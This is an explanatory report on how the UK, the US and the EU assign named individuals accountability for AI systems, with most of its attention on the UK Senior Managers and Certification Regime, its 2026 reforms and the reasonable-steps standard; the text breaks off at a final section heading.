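# Making Named People Accountable for AI Use in Firms and Government Agencies

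## What it means to make a named person accountable for AI

A law or regulator can require an organisation to name a person who must answer for some part of what it does. Several governments now apply this idea to the use of artificial intelligence (AI). In the United Kingdom, financial firms divide responsibility for their business among senior managers, whom two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), can fine personally. In the United States, each federal agency must designate a Chief AI Officer (CAIO). The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to assign people to oversee those systems.

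The named person is whoever a scheme identifies as answerable for an AI system, who may be a chief executive in one place and a fairly junior caseworker in another. Schemes also differ in what they let that person do about the AI and in what happens when it fails. But they all rest on the assumption, which could be false, that naming a person gives them both a reason to keep the AI under control and the means to do so.

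### Accountability and its neighbours

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a boss, a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens proposed this as a narrower alternative to the common use of the word for almost any virtue an institution might have, which he compared to a dustbin full of good intentions. He was writing about European government, but *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies his definition to machine learning.

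Suppose a bank's lending software turns away people who could easily have repaid. The regulator asks the head of consumer lending for the test results and approval papers. It then asks why the bank tested the software only on existing customers, decides whether that was good enough, and either closes the case or imposes a penalty. These steps cover every stage of Bovens's definition of accountability. Without the questioning, there would only be transparency, which Bovens treats as useful to accountability but insufficient for it. An agency that publishes a list of its AI systems is transparent about them, even if nobody has ever asked it to justify one.

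Under this definition, the consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal. A ruined career or a hostile televised hearing counts, as does a fine, so a scheme with no statutory penalty can still make a named person accountable. Accountability concerns past conduct, but Bovens points out that people who expect hard questions change their behaviour in advance. Any hope that naming someone will prevent harm, as well as identify a culprit, depends on this effect.

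Authority over an AI system is the practical power to approve, change, restrict or stop it, or to overturn its output. Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose acts or omissions helped cause the result. Legal liability is an obligation imposed by law, typically to pay compensation or a penalty, and it often falls on a company rather than its staff. Liability overlaps with accountability, since a fine on a manager is both a legal penalty and a consequence in Bovens's sense.

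The head of consumer lending could be accountable without having any of the rest. The regulator may summon the head of lending to explain the lending software even if an outside supplier built it, a predecessor approved it, only the IT department can switch it off, and rejected applicants can claim compensation only from the bank. An engineer in the IT department who is unknown to any regulator could stop the software in a minute.

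### The problem of many hands

Even when everyone is honest, a forum may struggle to find the right person to question. Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The problem worsens over time because committee members inherit rules they did not write and leave before their own rules take effect. Conduct then comes from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

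Bovens lists four ways for a forum to respond. It can pursue the organisation as a single body, call the person at the top to answer for everyone, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual on their own actions. Pursuing the organisation is convenient because the forum doesn't have to work out who did what. Calling in the person at the top is the usual method in politics. Thompson objected that hierarchical and collective responsibility both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what a person caused and whether they acted willingly.

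Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argued that holding individuals responsible in a large organisation is less hopeless than people assume. Much depends on how one describes the failure. Perhaps nobody caused "the oil spill", but a few identifiable people skipped the usual safety precautions on the well. Executives can also be responsible for a subordinate's mistake that they did not foresee, if mistakes of that kind are common enough for any competent official to expect them. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A manager cannot predict which loan applicants a model will misjudge, but can predict that it will misjudge some, and can ask how the bank would find out. Thompson conceded that even after the forum has given every individual a due share of blame, the damage may exceed the sum of the shares.

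AI increases the number of people who contribute to a decision, and many of them work for other organisations. One company trains a model on data that others collected or labelled. Another adapts it for lending or recruitment. A purchasing team buys the result, a manager decides where to use it, and an employee acts on its output. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations, among them chip makers, cloud providers, data annotators, model developers and investors. That figure covers the whole industry, with the densest coverage around large model developers, and far fewer organisations contribute to any single system. It still gives some idea of how far an investigation into one failure might have to extend.

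Knowledge is divided along the same lines. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study funded by Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them. The business that uses the AI understands its own use best but may know nothing of faults the developer has already found. Suppliers may keep such information confidential or may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when components from different companies interact in live use. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI as the main responsible party and extend regulation to its suppliers.

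A minister can order a civil servant to explain a decision, but a bank manager who wants an explanation from a model developer is entitled only to what the contract provides, which may be nothing. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, lengthen the chain further because one agent can start others. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) call this "recursive diffusion", meaning that the set of contributors keeps growing while the work is under way. Naming a person inside the organisation that uses the AI gives the forum someone to call, but it does not by itself give that person the explanation the forum wants.

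### Why British lawmakers turned to individuals

The most developed of the three schemes came out of a banking scandal and had nothing to do with AI. The financial crisis that began in 2007 forced the British state to rescue several banks, at a cash cost that peaked at £133 billion. Traders at several banks were then found to have manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013) recounts that Parliament set up a commission in July 2012 to examine the industry's standards and culture.

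The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that the existing system for approving individuals had created a "largely illusory impression of regulatory control". Regulators approved people for important posts, but nobody assigned them meaningful responsibilities, and penalties at the top were rare even after flagrant failures. Senior bankers pleaded ignorance, which the Commission thought was not always accidental. Executives knew that they would escape punishment for what they could not see, and "promptly donned the blindfolds". Where ignorance was implausible, they said that everyone had been party to the decision, which the Commission called the Murder on the Orient Express defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects committed the murder together.

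The Commission's answer was to have banks assign every key responsibility to a specific senior person who had formally accepted it. Boards and committees could still make decisions, and managers could still delegate, but the responsibility would stay with that person, since "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Commission also wanted the formal assignments to match who actually held power and influence inside the bank, evidently because it saw the danger that they might otherwise exist only on paper.

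Lawmakers kept fines for firms alongside penalties for individuals. The Commission wanted fines on banks to rise substantially, so that no bank could treat them as a business cost, and it expected regulators usually to win a case against a bank before bringing cases against individuals. Not all of its design survived. Under the original proposal, once regulators had won a case against a bank, the senior person responsible for that area would have had to show that he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The government endorsed the Commission's main findings but moved to abolish this reversed burden of proof before the new regime, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), started on 7 March 2016. In the *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill* debate (2016), transcribed by Parallel Parliament, one member of parliament had a hunch that abolition would make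 compliance less likely, but admitted that nobody knew.

The regime that emerged combines two of Bovens's strategies. The regulator calls managers to account because of their position, but they are judged on their own conduct. This partly answers Thompson's objection to punishing people merely for being in charge.

Both of the bankers' excuses have counterparts in AI. "Nobody can see inside the model" is a plea of ignorance, and "the supplier, the IT department and the risk committee all signed it off" is the Orient Express defence. The comparison is imperfect, because the Commission was dealing with executives who could have found out what was going on and had reasons not to, whereas a manager who uses a supplier's secret model may try hard to understand it and fail. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, writing in early 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee heard evidence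 that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque AI tools. The threat of a penalty works on people who have chosen not to find out, but it is much less clear what it does for people who try and fail, except perhaps to make them refuse the tool.

### Where to attach the name

A scheme can name the executive who runs the part of the business that uses the AI. The head of insurance claims then answers for claims, whether people or software handle them. Britain takes this approach. Its appeal is that the person who gains from faster or cheaper decisions also answers for the bad ones, and so has a motive to ask hard questions before buying. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that such an executive could escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of technology and risk. The main weakness is that someone can be very good at running a claims department and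 have no idea how to judge a model's test results.

The American approach is to appoint an officer specifically for AI. This officer can know the technology, see every system the organisation uses, and set common rules for all of them, which no head of a single department is in a position to do. Thompson's later work gives a theoretical argument for this approach. Thompson argued that adding a duty to the job descriptions of existing staff will not solve the problem of many hands, and that the organisation needs new posts whose holders watch over its structure and recommend changes. Thompson recognised the irony that these posts add still more hands, and insisted that the people in them need independence and information. An AI officer may have neither. The departments usually own the systems and the budgets, and their heads may be happy to treat AI as the officer's problem.

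In the EU, the named person is the overseer, who watches a particular system in use and is much closer to the individual decision. The hope is that someone looking at the output can catch a mistake before an applicant is wrongly denied a job or a loan. But an overseer who reviews one case at a time may never notice that the system goes wrong for a whole group of people, and usually cannot fix the system. Reed and colleagues also see a clear risk that people in this role stop exercising independent judgement and approve whatever the AI suggests.

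An organisation can have all three, and a large bank in Europe might well do so. But each additional person's responsibilities need a clear boundary, or the problem of many hands returns, with responsibility spread across several named people. Addleshaw Goddard raise the case of a manager who approved a tool but was not responsible for how it performed afterwards. If the tool worked when it was approved but deteriorated over the following year, the approver, the AI officer and the overseer could each blame the other two with some justification.

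### Clarifying authority or only formalising it

It is better to ask what changed when a person was named than whether naming them does any good, which is too vague to investigate. A scheme clarifies authority over an AI system if it changes who can make decisions about the system or makes known who already could. It merely formalises authority if it records a name without changing that person's power, information or time.

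Suppose the bank in the lending software example records its head of consumer lending as the person responsible for the software. If the bank also gives the head of lending the right to suspend the software and sends over its error figures every month, the scheme has changed who can decide. If the head of lending already had that right, but branch staff who could see that something was wrong did not know whom to call, the scheme has clarified authority by publishing it, which is a smaller but real achievement. If the IT department keeps the switch, the error figures go to the supplier, and the head of lending has no time to read them anyway, the bank has formalised responsibility without changing or clarifying who can decide.

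All these banks would hold the same document, so it can't show how they differ. The Commission had found this problem in banking, where it described "Potemkin villages" that gave the appearance of control without the reality. The evidence has to come from who has actually stopped or altered a system, what reports reach the named person, and how much time that person has left in the working week to read them.

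Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for the bad outcome in which a person is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. They derived it from coding 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and it accounts for only six of more than 560 coded passages. That is thin support, and the researchers warn that their counts do not measure how common a condition is. Their work shows that some scholars and practitioners recognise the pattern, but not whether the typical named person is in that position.

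Checking an arrangement only once may also mislead, because either outcome can turn into the other over time. A manager who faces a personal fine has a good reason to refuse the role until the bank grants the power to shut the system down and access to its error figures, so being named on paper could lead to real authority. The Commission hoped for roughly this when it wrote of giving executives an incentive to know what was happening on their watch. This assumes that the named person is senior enough to bargain. A junior overseer who asks for the power to shut down a profitable system may be told that the job is to review cases, and will still be the person named on the file when a case goes wrong.

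## How UK financial firms assign AI to senior managers

Under the SM&CR, each British financial firm must choose its named people, mostly executives, and write down their responsibilities before anything goes wrong. The regime's designers had bankers in mind, so a firm that buys an AI system has to fit it into categories meant for business lines, risk departments and computer systems.

### The parts of the regime

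The regime places more duties on some firms than on others. Banks, building societies, insurers and the largest investment firms are "dual-regulated", meaning the PRA supervises their financial soundness and the FCA supervises their conduct. The FCA alone supervises other financial firms, from fund managers to mortgage brokers, and classes them as Enhanced, Core or Limited Scope. Enhanced firms are large and have duties similar to a bank's.

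To decide who will be accountable for its new lending software, the bank in the earlier example starts with the senior management functions, which are posts that the regulators have defined and numbered. The chief executive is SMF1, the chief risk officer SMF4 and the chief operations officer SMF24. Before someone takes up one of these posts, the bank must check that the candidate is fit and proper for it, and the regulators must approve the appointment. According to the FCA's policy statement *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (PS26/6, 2026), the FCA decided 99.7% of applications in its latest reported quarter within the statutory three months. A stand-in can fill a vacancy for 12 weeks without approval. Since April 2026, the stand-in can also stay on until the regulator decides, provided that the firm applies within those 12 weeks. The conduct rules for senior managers now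 bind stand-ins too, so someone is still accountable for the bank's models during a vacancy in the risk department.

The regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as the firm's defences against financial crime, and the firm must give each one to a senior manager. The FCA expects the holder to be the most senior person who manages that area, and allows firms to split a responsibility between people only in some circumstances. None of the prescribed responsibilities is for AI. The larger firms must also make sure that one or more senior managers have overall responsibility for every activity, business area and management function. This rule covers the lending software, because lending is a business area whether people or software do it.

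The bank sends regulators a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager. A management responsibilities map shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. If the bank's consumer lending software goes wrong, an investigator can use the statements to find who is responsible for consumer lending, and the map to find that person's superiors and colleagues.

Certified staff rank below the senior managers and have jobs in which they could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. The firm assesses and certifies them every year. Conduct rules, which require integrity and due skill among other things, cover nearly everyone at the firm, but not ancillary staff such as caterers. Senior managers must also follow some extra conduct rules. A data scientist who tunes a lending model could easily be subject only to the general conduct rules.

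| Part of the regime | What it does | Which firms it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management functions | Define the top posts and who may hold them | All, though smaller firms have fewer posts |
| Prescribed responsibilities | List duties that a senior manager must take on | Dual-regulated, Enhanced and Core |
| Overall responsibility rule | Puts every activity under a senior manager | Dual-regulated and Enhanced |
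| Statement of responsibilities | Records what one senior manager answers for | All |
| Management responsibilities map | Shows how the statements fit together | Dual-regulated and Enhanced |
| Certification | Makes the firm vouch each year for staff in risky jobs | All |
| Conduct rules | Set basic standards of behaviour | All |

### Why there is no senior management function for AI

In October 2022, *DP5/22*, a joint discussion paper from the Bank of England and the FCA, raised the possibility of creating a senior management function for AI, or a prescribed responsibility for AI that an existing senior manager would take on. It also suggested certifying the people who develop or deploy AI, modelled on an existing rule for algorithmic trading. That rule requires firms to certify anyone who approves a trading algorithm for use, approves changes to it, or has significant responsibility for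 monitoring it.

One reason for the regulators to act was that the AI Public-Private Forum, which brought them together with people from industry, had found that firms were unsure how to divide responsibility for AI and that boards and senior managers might not understand its risks. To address this, the regulators considered asking candidates for senior posts about AI in their interviews. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, had also advised its members to consider requiring firms to designate senior managers to oversee AI, and to have someone with the relevant skills sign off each system's first use and any substantial update. But the Bank of England and its fellow regulators thought that AI had arguably not become important or widespread enough to justify a new post. They made this argument a month before the release of ChatGPT, and it has dated more than the rest of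 the paper.

The regulators summarised the 54 responses a year later in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023). They had formally asked about a new prescribed responsibility, not a new post, although most of the arguments would apply to either. Most respondents opposed it. Several argued that a firm has too many AI applications for one person to answer for, or that existing prescribed responsibilities and statements of responsibilities already covered them or could do so. Many wanted the part of the business that uses a system to remain accountable for it. Some objected on principle to rules that single out a technology. Two worried about the chief operations officer, who would probably receive the new duty on top of an already large job.

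Those who favoured a prescribed responsibility for AI thought it would create an incentive for meaningful accountability. Two of them added that it would give regulators a single point of contact.

The objection about numbers is convincing if the new duty means answering for every output of every model, but much weaker if it means keeping a complete list of the firm's AI systems, setting common rules for testing them and making sure each has an owner. One person can do that in a large firm, and the head of each business line can still answer for the results. When asked about governance in general, some respondents proposed a similar arrangement, with a central AI function or committee, and the Bank of England noted that a firm could combine this with accountability in the business areas.

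The objection about neutrality is weaker than it seems, because the regulators already had a certification function for trading algorithms. They were therefore willing to single out a technology when they thought it risky enough.

The responses are weak evidence of whether the existing structure works. Banks made up about a fifth of the respondents and industry bodies almost a quarter, and both had an interest in avoiding a new duty. The regulators did not attribute views to named respondents, and mostly reported how many held each view as "most", "several" or "some". The answers were also mixed. Most respondents thought that existing governance was adequate or that firms were already adapting it, yet several asked the regulators to clarify who within a firm is accountable for AI, and some doubted that firms had the skills to oversee it properly. Most also wanted practical guidance on "reasonable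 steps", the standard by which the regulators judge senior managers.

The feedback statement contained no policy proposals, so the regulators neither created an AI post nor formally rejected one. In a 2024 letter to the government, the Bank of England described its framework as "well equipped" to capture firms' use of AI and cited the feedback as confirmation.

### Where responsibility for AI lands

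No senior manager post is dedicated to the lending software, so responsibility for it falls to at least three people. The chief operations officer answers for the bank's technology, the chief risk officer for its risk controls, and the head of consumer lending for the business that uses the software. The Bank of England pointed out that, under the overall responsibility rule, any use of AI in one of the larger firms must fall within some senior manager's responsibilities. In these firms, at least on paper, the danger is that several managers are responsible for the same system, rather than none. Suppose the software rejects good applicants because the technology department changed a data feed and the risk department's monthly checks missed the effect. All three executives are connected to the failure in some way, and their statements of responsibilities may not show which of them was responsible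 for it.

An executive who runs a business area and holds no other senior management function needs approval for the "other overall responsibility" function, SMF18. The FCA expects the holder to be the most senior person in the area who reports to the firm's governing body. If the head of consumer lending reports to a head of retail banking, who reports to the board, the head of retail banking is more likely to be the senior manager. That person has enough power to switch the software off, but may also oversee mortgages, cards and several hundred branches, and may know only what the head of lending passes on about the software.

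A writing assistant that every department uses has no obvious business owner, so responsibility for it would probably fall to the chief operations officer because it is technology. However, the risk depends on how each department uses it. An assistant that drafts internal memos is mostly an IT matter, but if the complaints team uses it to write to customers, the head of complaints can better judge the harm it could do.

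Smaller firms face a different difficulty, because the chief operations function, the chief risk function and the overall responsibility rule do not apply to Core or Limited Scope firms. A Core mortgage broker that uses a chatbot to question customers still has senior managers, perhaps a chief executive and a compliance officer, who answer for the parts of the business they run. But no rule requires the broker to assign each of its activities to a senior manager. This hardly matters in a firm of ten people, where everyone knows who bought the chatbot, but it may matter more in a firm just below the Enhanced threshold.

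For the larger banks, the PRA has come close to imposing the duty that most respondents opposed. In May 2023, five months before the feedback statement, it published the supervisory statement *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), which took effect a year later. The PRA expects each bank within its scope to identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for the bank's framework for managing its models, including the model inventory, development standards, independent validation and the correction of faults. The bank can choose the senior manager who best suits its structure, and the people who own, build and use particular models keep their own responsibilities.

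This adds a responsibility that the three-way division lacks. The head of consumer lending answers for the lending model's results, while a different named person answers for whether the bank knows the model exists and whether anyone independent has tested it. The principles cover AI models, and they apply to models from outside suppliers as well as the bank's own. Because they don't depend on a definition of AI, they avoid the complaint about singling out a technology. However, the framework can help only if the bank recognises something as a model. Lending software plainly qualifies, but a general-purpose assistant is harder to classify, and a bank that treats it as ordinary office software may never put it in the inventory.

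The scope is also narrow. The PRA first proposed to cover all UK-incorporated banks and building societies and the investment firms it supervises. The final statement applies only to those with permission to calculate their regulatory capital using internal models, which tend to be the larger ones. It does not cover insurers, fund managers, brokers or the UK branches of foreign banks. The Bank of England reported that respondents to the discussion paper generally considered the principles sufficient for the risks of AI models, though they saw areas the PRA could strengthen or clarify.

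The best-known figures on whom firms name come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024. It is now out of date, since firms had barely begun to use AI agents at the time. Of the 118 firms that responded, 84% reported having an accountable person for their AI framework, and 72% said that their executive leadership was accountable for particular uses of AI. Most firms listed three or more accountable people or bodies. Naming someone was therefore normal practice by 2024, even though no rule mentioned AI.

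The survey supports few other conclusions, because firms described their own arrangements, "executive leadership" could mean one approved senior manager or an entire committee, and nobody asked whether the accountable person had ever stopped a system. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The accountable executive at a firm that only partly understands a system is unlikely to understand it much better.

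### The reforms of 2026

The British government, the FCA and the PRA now aim to halve the regime's regulatory burden. The work has two phases, and the second needs an Act of Parliament.

The first phase took effect mainly in April and July 2026. Firms used to send the regulators an updated statement of responsibilities whenever one changed. In PS26/6 the FCA gave them up to six months to send updated statements and maps, and if a document changes several times in that period, they need to send only the latest version. The FCA also raised some of the financial thresholds for Enhanced firms by 30%, in line with inflation, and removed about 15% of certification roles because they overlapped. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that a manager already certified as a "material risk taker", for example, no longer needs a second certificate as a significant manager.

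HM Treasury, the finance ministry, announced in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) that the second phase would repeal the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and remove certification from the Act altogether. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) identifies the certification provisions as sections 63E and 63F. The regulators could then decide what to require in their own rulebooks. They would also gain the power to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. These managers would have the same duties as other senior managers. The government would time the repeal so that there was no gap before the replacement rules took effect.

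The Financial Services and Markets Bill would change the statutory requirements. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that, as of 27 November, the Bill had passed through the House of Lords and reached the committee stage in the House of Commons. The existing requirements apply until Parliament passes the Bill and the government brings it into force.

The regulators did not wait for it before opening consultations, which run from 22 October 2026 to 22 January 2027. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), the FCA estimates that its proposals would cut firms' annual compliance costs by £229.9 million, or about 53%, after one-off costs of £61.7 million. The FCA expects to publish final requirements in the first half of 2027 and implement them in the second half. The 139,000 people perform about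 261,000 certification functions, almost two each, which gives some support to the complaint that the regime duplicates itself.

Most of the industry sees these changes as cutting paperwork. A significant majority of the 58 respondents to the Treasury's consultation favoured taking certification out of the Act. Firms with many certified staff described carrying out thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Respondents also complained of having to update statements of responsibilities when someone covered for a colleague or when reporting lines changed. Insurers mainly criticise the pace, and the Lloyd's Market Association wants faster implementation, according to *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026). The industry has a serious argument, because a certificate that nobody takes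 seriously gives its holder no authority, and a manager who signs fewer forms might have time to read the error figures.

The reforms can also be read as weakening Britain's record of who is responsible for what. Some respondents to the Treasury argued that statutory requirements stop firms from diluting responsibilities through inconsistent internal arrangements. Others worried that regulators would learn less about turnover in senior posts if they no longer approved every appointment. In Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*, lawyers warn that the changes could let in unsuitable senior managers. EconoTimes reports that the FCA concedes the proposals could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. The FCA relies on firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability as safeguards.

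Moving requirements from an Act to a rulebook also means that regulators can later weaken them after a consultation, whereas only Parliament can amend an Act. Professional Adviser's *Lords warns financial services bill could weaken regulators' accountability* (2026) reports a related but broader concern, raised in June by the Lords committee that scrutinises financial regulation, that the Bill could make the regulators' accountability to Parliament redundant. The committee was not writing about senior managers in particular.

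The new timetable for statements of responsibilities probably does modest harm in cases involving AI. Temporary delegations and altered reporting lines matter little in most investigations, but they could determine who was in charge of a model in the month it failed. Suppose a bank's lending software passes from the head of lending to the chief operations officer in May and to the chief risk officer in August. The regulators might receive only the August version of the statement. The bank must still keep the earlier versions, so an investigator can reconstruct the sequence, but the investigator won't have copies of them that the bank submitted before anyone knew the software would fail.

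Ending certification could matter more. Senior managers rarely approve changes to a model or watch its daily output. People several levels below them do that. The certification function for algorithmic trading is the closest thing the regime has to a register of people chosen for their control over an automated system, and in 2022 the regulators considered creating a similar one for AI. If they abolish certification as proposed, firms will still have to check that such people are competent, but the trading function would presumably disappear too. The regulators would then have no ready-made way to make firms identify the people who can change or stop an AI system.

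## What UK senior managers must do about AI, and who has been penalised

The FCA and the PRA have two main ways to penalise a senior manager when an AI system harms customers: the duty of responsibility and the conduct rules. Under both, they must show that the manager personally fell short, so the harm alone does not put the manager in breach. Neither the duty nor the rules were written with AI in mind, and British regulators, lawyers and politicians now disagree about how much a senior manager has to know and do before relying on an AI system.

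### The duty of responsibility

Parliament wrote the duty of responsibility into the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. To penalise a senior manager under it, a regulator must prove that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the firm broke it; and
3. the manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in that position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

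A case under the duty of responsibility fails if the firm broke no rule, however careless the manager was. This protects managers more than it might seem to. Banks are allowed to refuse to lend, so a bank whose lending software wrongly turns someone away has not necessarily broken a rule. But thousands of wrong refusals that nobody noticed could put the bank in breach of the rules on systems and controls, or of the Consumer Duty, the FCA's requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

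Under the FCA's guidance, investigators look at how the firm worked in practice, as well as at the statement of responsibilities, to decide who was responsible. So an executive who informally took over the lending software cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to an out-of-date statement.

Most of the argument is about what counts as reasonable steps. The law firm Doyle Clayton describes the test as objective, based on what a reasonable senior manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done. Under the FCA's guidance, the standard is what a competent manager would have done at the time, without hindsight. This matters for AI because people keep discovering new ways for models to fail. An executive who approved a chatbot in 2023 should have that decision judged by 2023 standards. But the duty also covers breaches that continue, so if the chatbot was still misleading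 customers in 2026, the executive would have to explain why nobody had applied what the industry had learned since.

The regulator carries the burden of proof, since the government abandoned the proposal to make managers prove their innocence. Lawyers at Doyle Clayton nevertheless tell senior managers that they will have to show evidence that they took all reasonable steps, and that they should record every decision. This advice is compatible with the burden of proof, because a regulator that finds no test results, no minutes and no sign that the manager ever asked a question has strong support for its case, and a manager without records will struggle to answer it. Executives therefore have a strong incentive to create records about AI, but a weaker incentive to control the AI, because they can keep extensive records without acting on them.

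### What counts as reasonable steps

The FCA publishes a list of factors it may consider. They apply to every kind of failure, not just those involving AI, so the right-hand column below shows what they mean for the bank's lending software.

| What the FCA considers | What an investigator might ask about the lending software |
|---|---|
| The manager's role, and the scale and complexity of the business | Did the manager run one lending team with one model, or a division with fifty? |
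| Whether the manager considered the available information carefully and reached a reasonable conclusion | Did the manager read the validation report, and did the decision to launch fit what was in it? |
| What the manager knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns | Had the FCA already warned firms about this kind of failure? |
| Whether the manager dealt promptly with actual or suspected problems | How long after the first odd refusals did somebody suspend the software? |
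| Whether the manager delegated to a suitable person and then supervised that person | Could the head of modelling really judge the supplier's tests? |
| Whether reporting lines were clear and worked | Did branch staff who saw bad refusals know whom to tell? |
| Whether the manager tried to understand the business, sought explanations and took expert advice where needed | Did the manager ask why approval rates had dropped in one region? |
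| Whether there was an orderly handover between managers | Did the previous manager pass on the list of known faults? |

Most of these questions concern ordinary management, and a head of retail banking who knows nothing about machine learning could answer them well. Only one or two require technical knowledge of the model.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reaches a similar list by working from past enforcement cases, several of which concerned the governance of new IT systems. In its view, senior managers must think carefully about what an AI tool is for, understand what it depends on, look at how their firm prepared and tested it, approve it with care and then measure how it performs. It also advises managers to find out where their business area already uses AI, which can be difficult because any employee can open a chatbot. The law firm concedes that some of this may be unrealistic. Training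 and expert advice take time and money, and a supplier that treats its model as a trade secret may leave even a willing manager with little to examine.

A manager who meets that obstacle can still have the bank test the tool on its own past applications without seeing inside it, restrict the tool to small loans, or refuse to buy it. Firms want to know whether refusing to buy counts as a step that the regulator can reasonably expect, because a regulator that expected it often would in effect be banning opaque models.

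### The conduct rules

A regulator can also act against a manager for breaking the conduct rules, and it does not have to prove a separate breach by the firm first. Doyle Clayton list the four extra rules for senior managers, who must take reasonable steps to ensure that:

- the firm controls their part of the business effectively;
- their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements; and
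- they delegate only to appropriate people, and oversee the work they have delegated.

Senior managers must also disclose any information that the FCA or the PRA would reasonably expect to receive. A head of retail banking who learns that the bank's lending software has misjudged applicants for six months may therefore have to tell the regulator as well as fix it.

The rule on delegation assumes that the task goes to an "appropriate person", which software cannot be. A manager who hands a task to an AI system has therefore presumably delegated it to whoever runs the system, or has not delegated it at all. In either case, the manager cannot shift blame to the system as if it were a subordinate.

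Under the FCA's guidance, someone breaks a conduct rule only if they are personally culpable, meaning that their conduct was deliberate or fell below the standard reasonable in all the circumstances. Inaction can also be culpable, and Doyle Clayton note that regulators are as interested in what a manager failed to do as in what the manager did. A case about AI would probably depend on the same evidence whether the regulator used the conduct rules or the route that requires a breach by the firm, since reasonableness is central to both. The main difference is that the conduct rules allow action against a manager who ran a lending model recklessly even if the bank, through luck, never broke a rule.

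### The dispute over managers who cannot see inside the model

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025 and reported on 20 January 2026. David Geale, who heads payments and digital finance at the FCA, testified that individuals are "on the hook" when AI harms consumers. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, Geale said that senior managers should be able to show that they understood and controlled the risks in their areas, and that the existing framework covered this without a new senior management function.

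Many who gave evidence found this too vague. The Committee had already heard that some senior managers struggled to assess opaque tools, and stakeholders complained that nobody had made clear what was expected of them under the SM&CR. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), industry stakeholders think it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand, while the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect senior managers to understand them to some extent.

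Part of this dispute arises because "understand" can mean two things. One is knowing why a large model produced a particular answer. Very few people in any bank could do that, and a rule requiring it would punish managers for the limits of current science. The other is knowing how often the system is wrong, which customers suffer when it is, and how to switch it off. A competent executive can understand a model in this sense, as executives already do with other complicated things they did not build. Geale's reference to risks being "understood and controlled" fits the second meaning better, but the FCA did not say so explicitly, and a manager whose career depends on the difference might reasonably want the FCA to confirm it in writing.

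Addleshaw Goddard report that the Committee appeared to have received evidence that unclear standards and fear of personal liability were holding back AI adoption in some areas. That evidence is ambiguous. The threat of a penalty worked as the regime's designers hoped if executives declined tools they could not test, but it did harm if they declined tools that would have served customers better than the existing process. No regulator would receive a complaint about that harm.

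The Committee concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and the level of assurance expected from senior managers. The Committee was right to ask about assurance, because managers already knew that they were responsible and wanted to know how much testing would be enough. It could only recommend this guidance because it has no power to impose legal obligations, as HFW's *AI in financial services* points out. Eight days later, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that legal experts were also calling on the FCA to fill gaps in its rules.

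The replies came out on 16 April 2026. Wiles (2026), in *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, reports that all three bodies rejected the Committee's description of their approach. The FCA repeated that its rules on conduct, governance, systems and controls, and consumer protection already applied to AI. It also cited its 2024 AI Update, which, in Regulation Tomorrow's summary, set out how the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR apply to firms' use of AI. This was a rather weak answer to the Committee, since the Update had been available throughout the inquiry and firms had still complained that they did not know what the regime required. The Bank of England offered something more specific, its principles for managing models, which it intended to build on during 2026.

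According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA has committed to publishing examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules. Henrike Mueller, who manages the FCA's AI strategy team, wrote in a June post that the document needed to "answer the most urgent questions" (quoted in the trade publication FOW, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray reported that the document was expected to become the FCA's practical benchmark.

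### What the FCA published in October 2026

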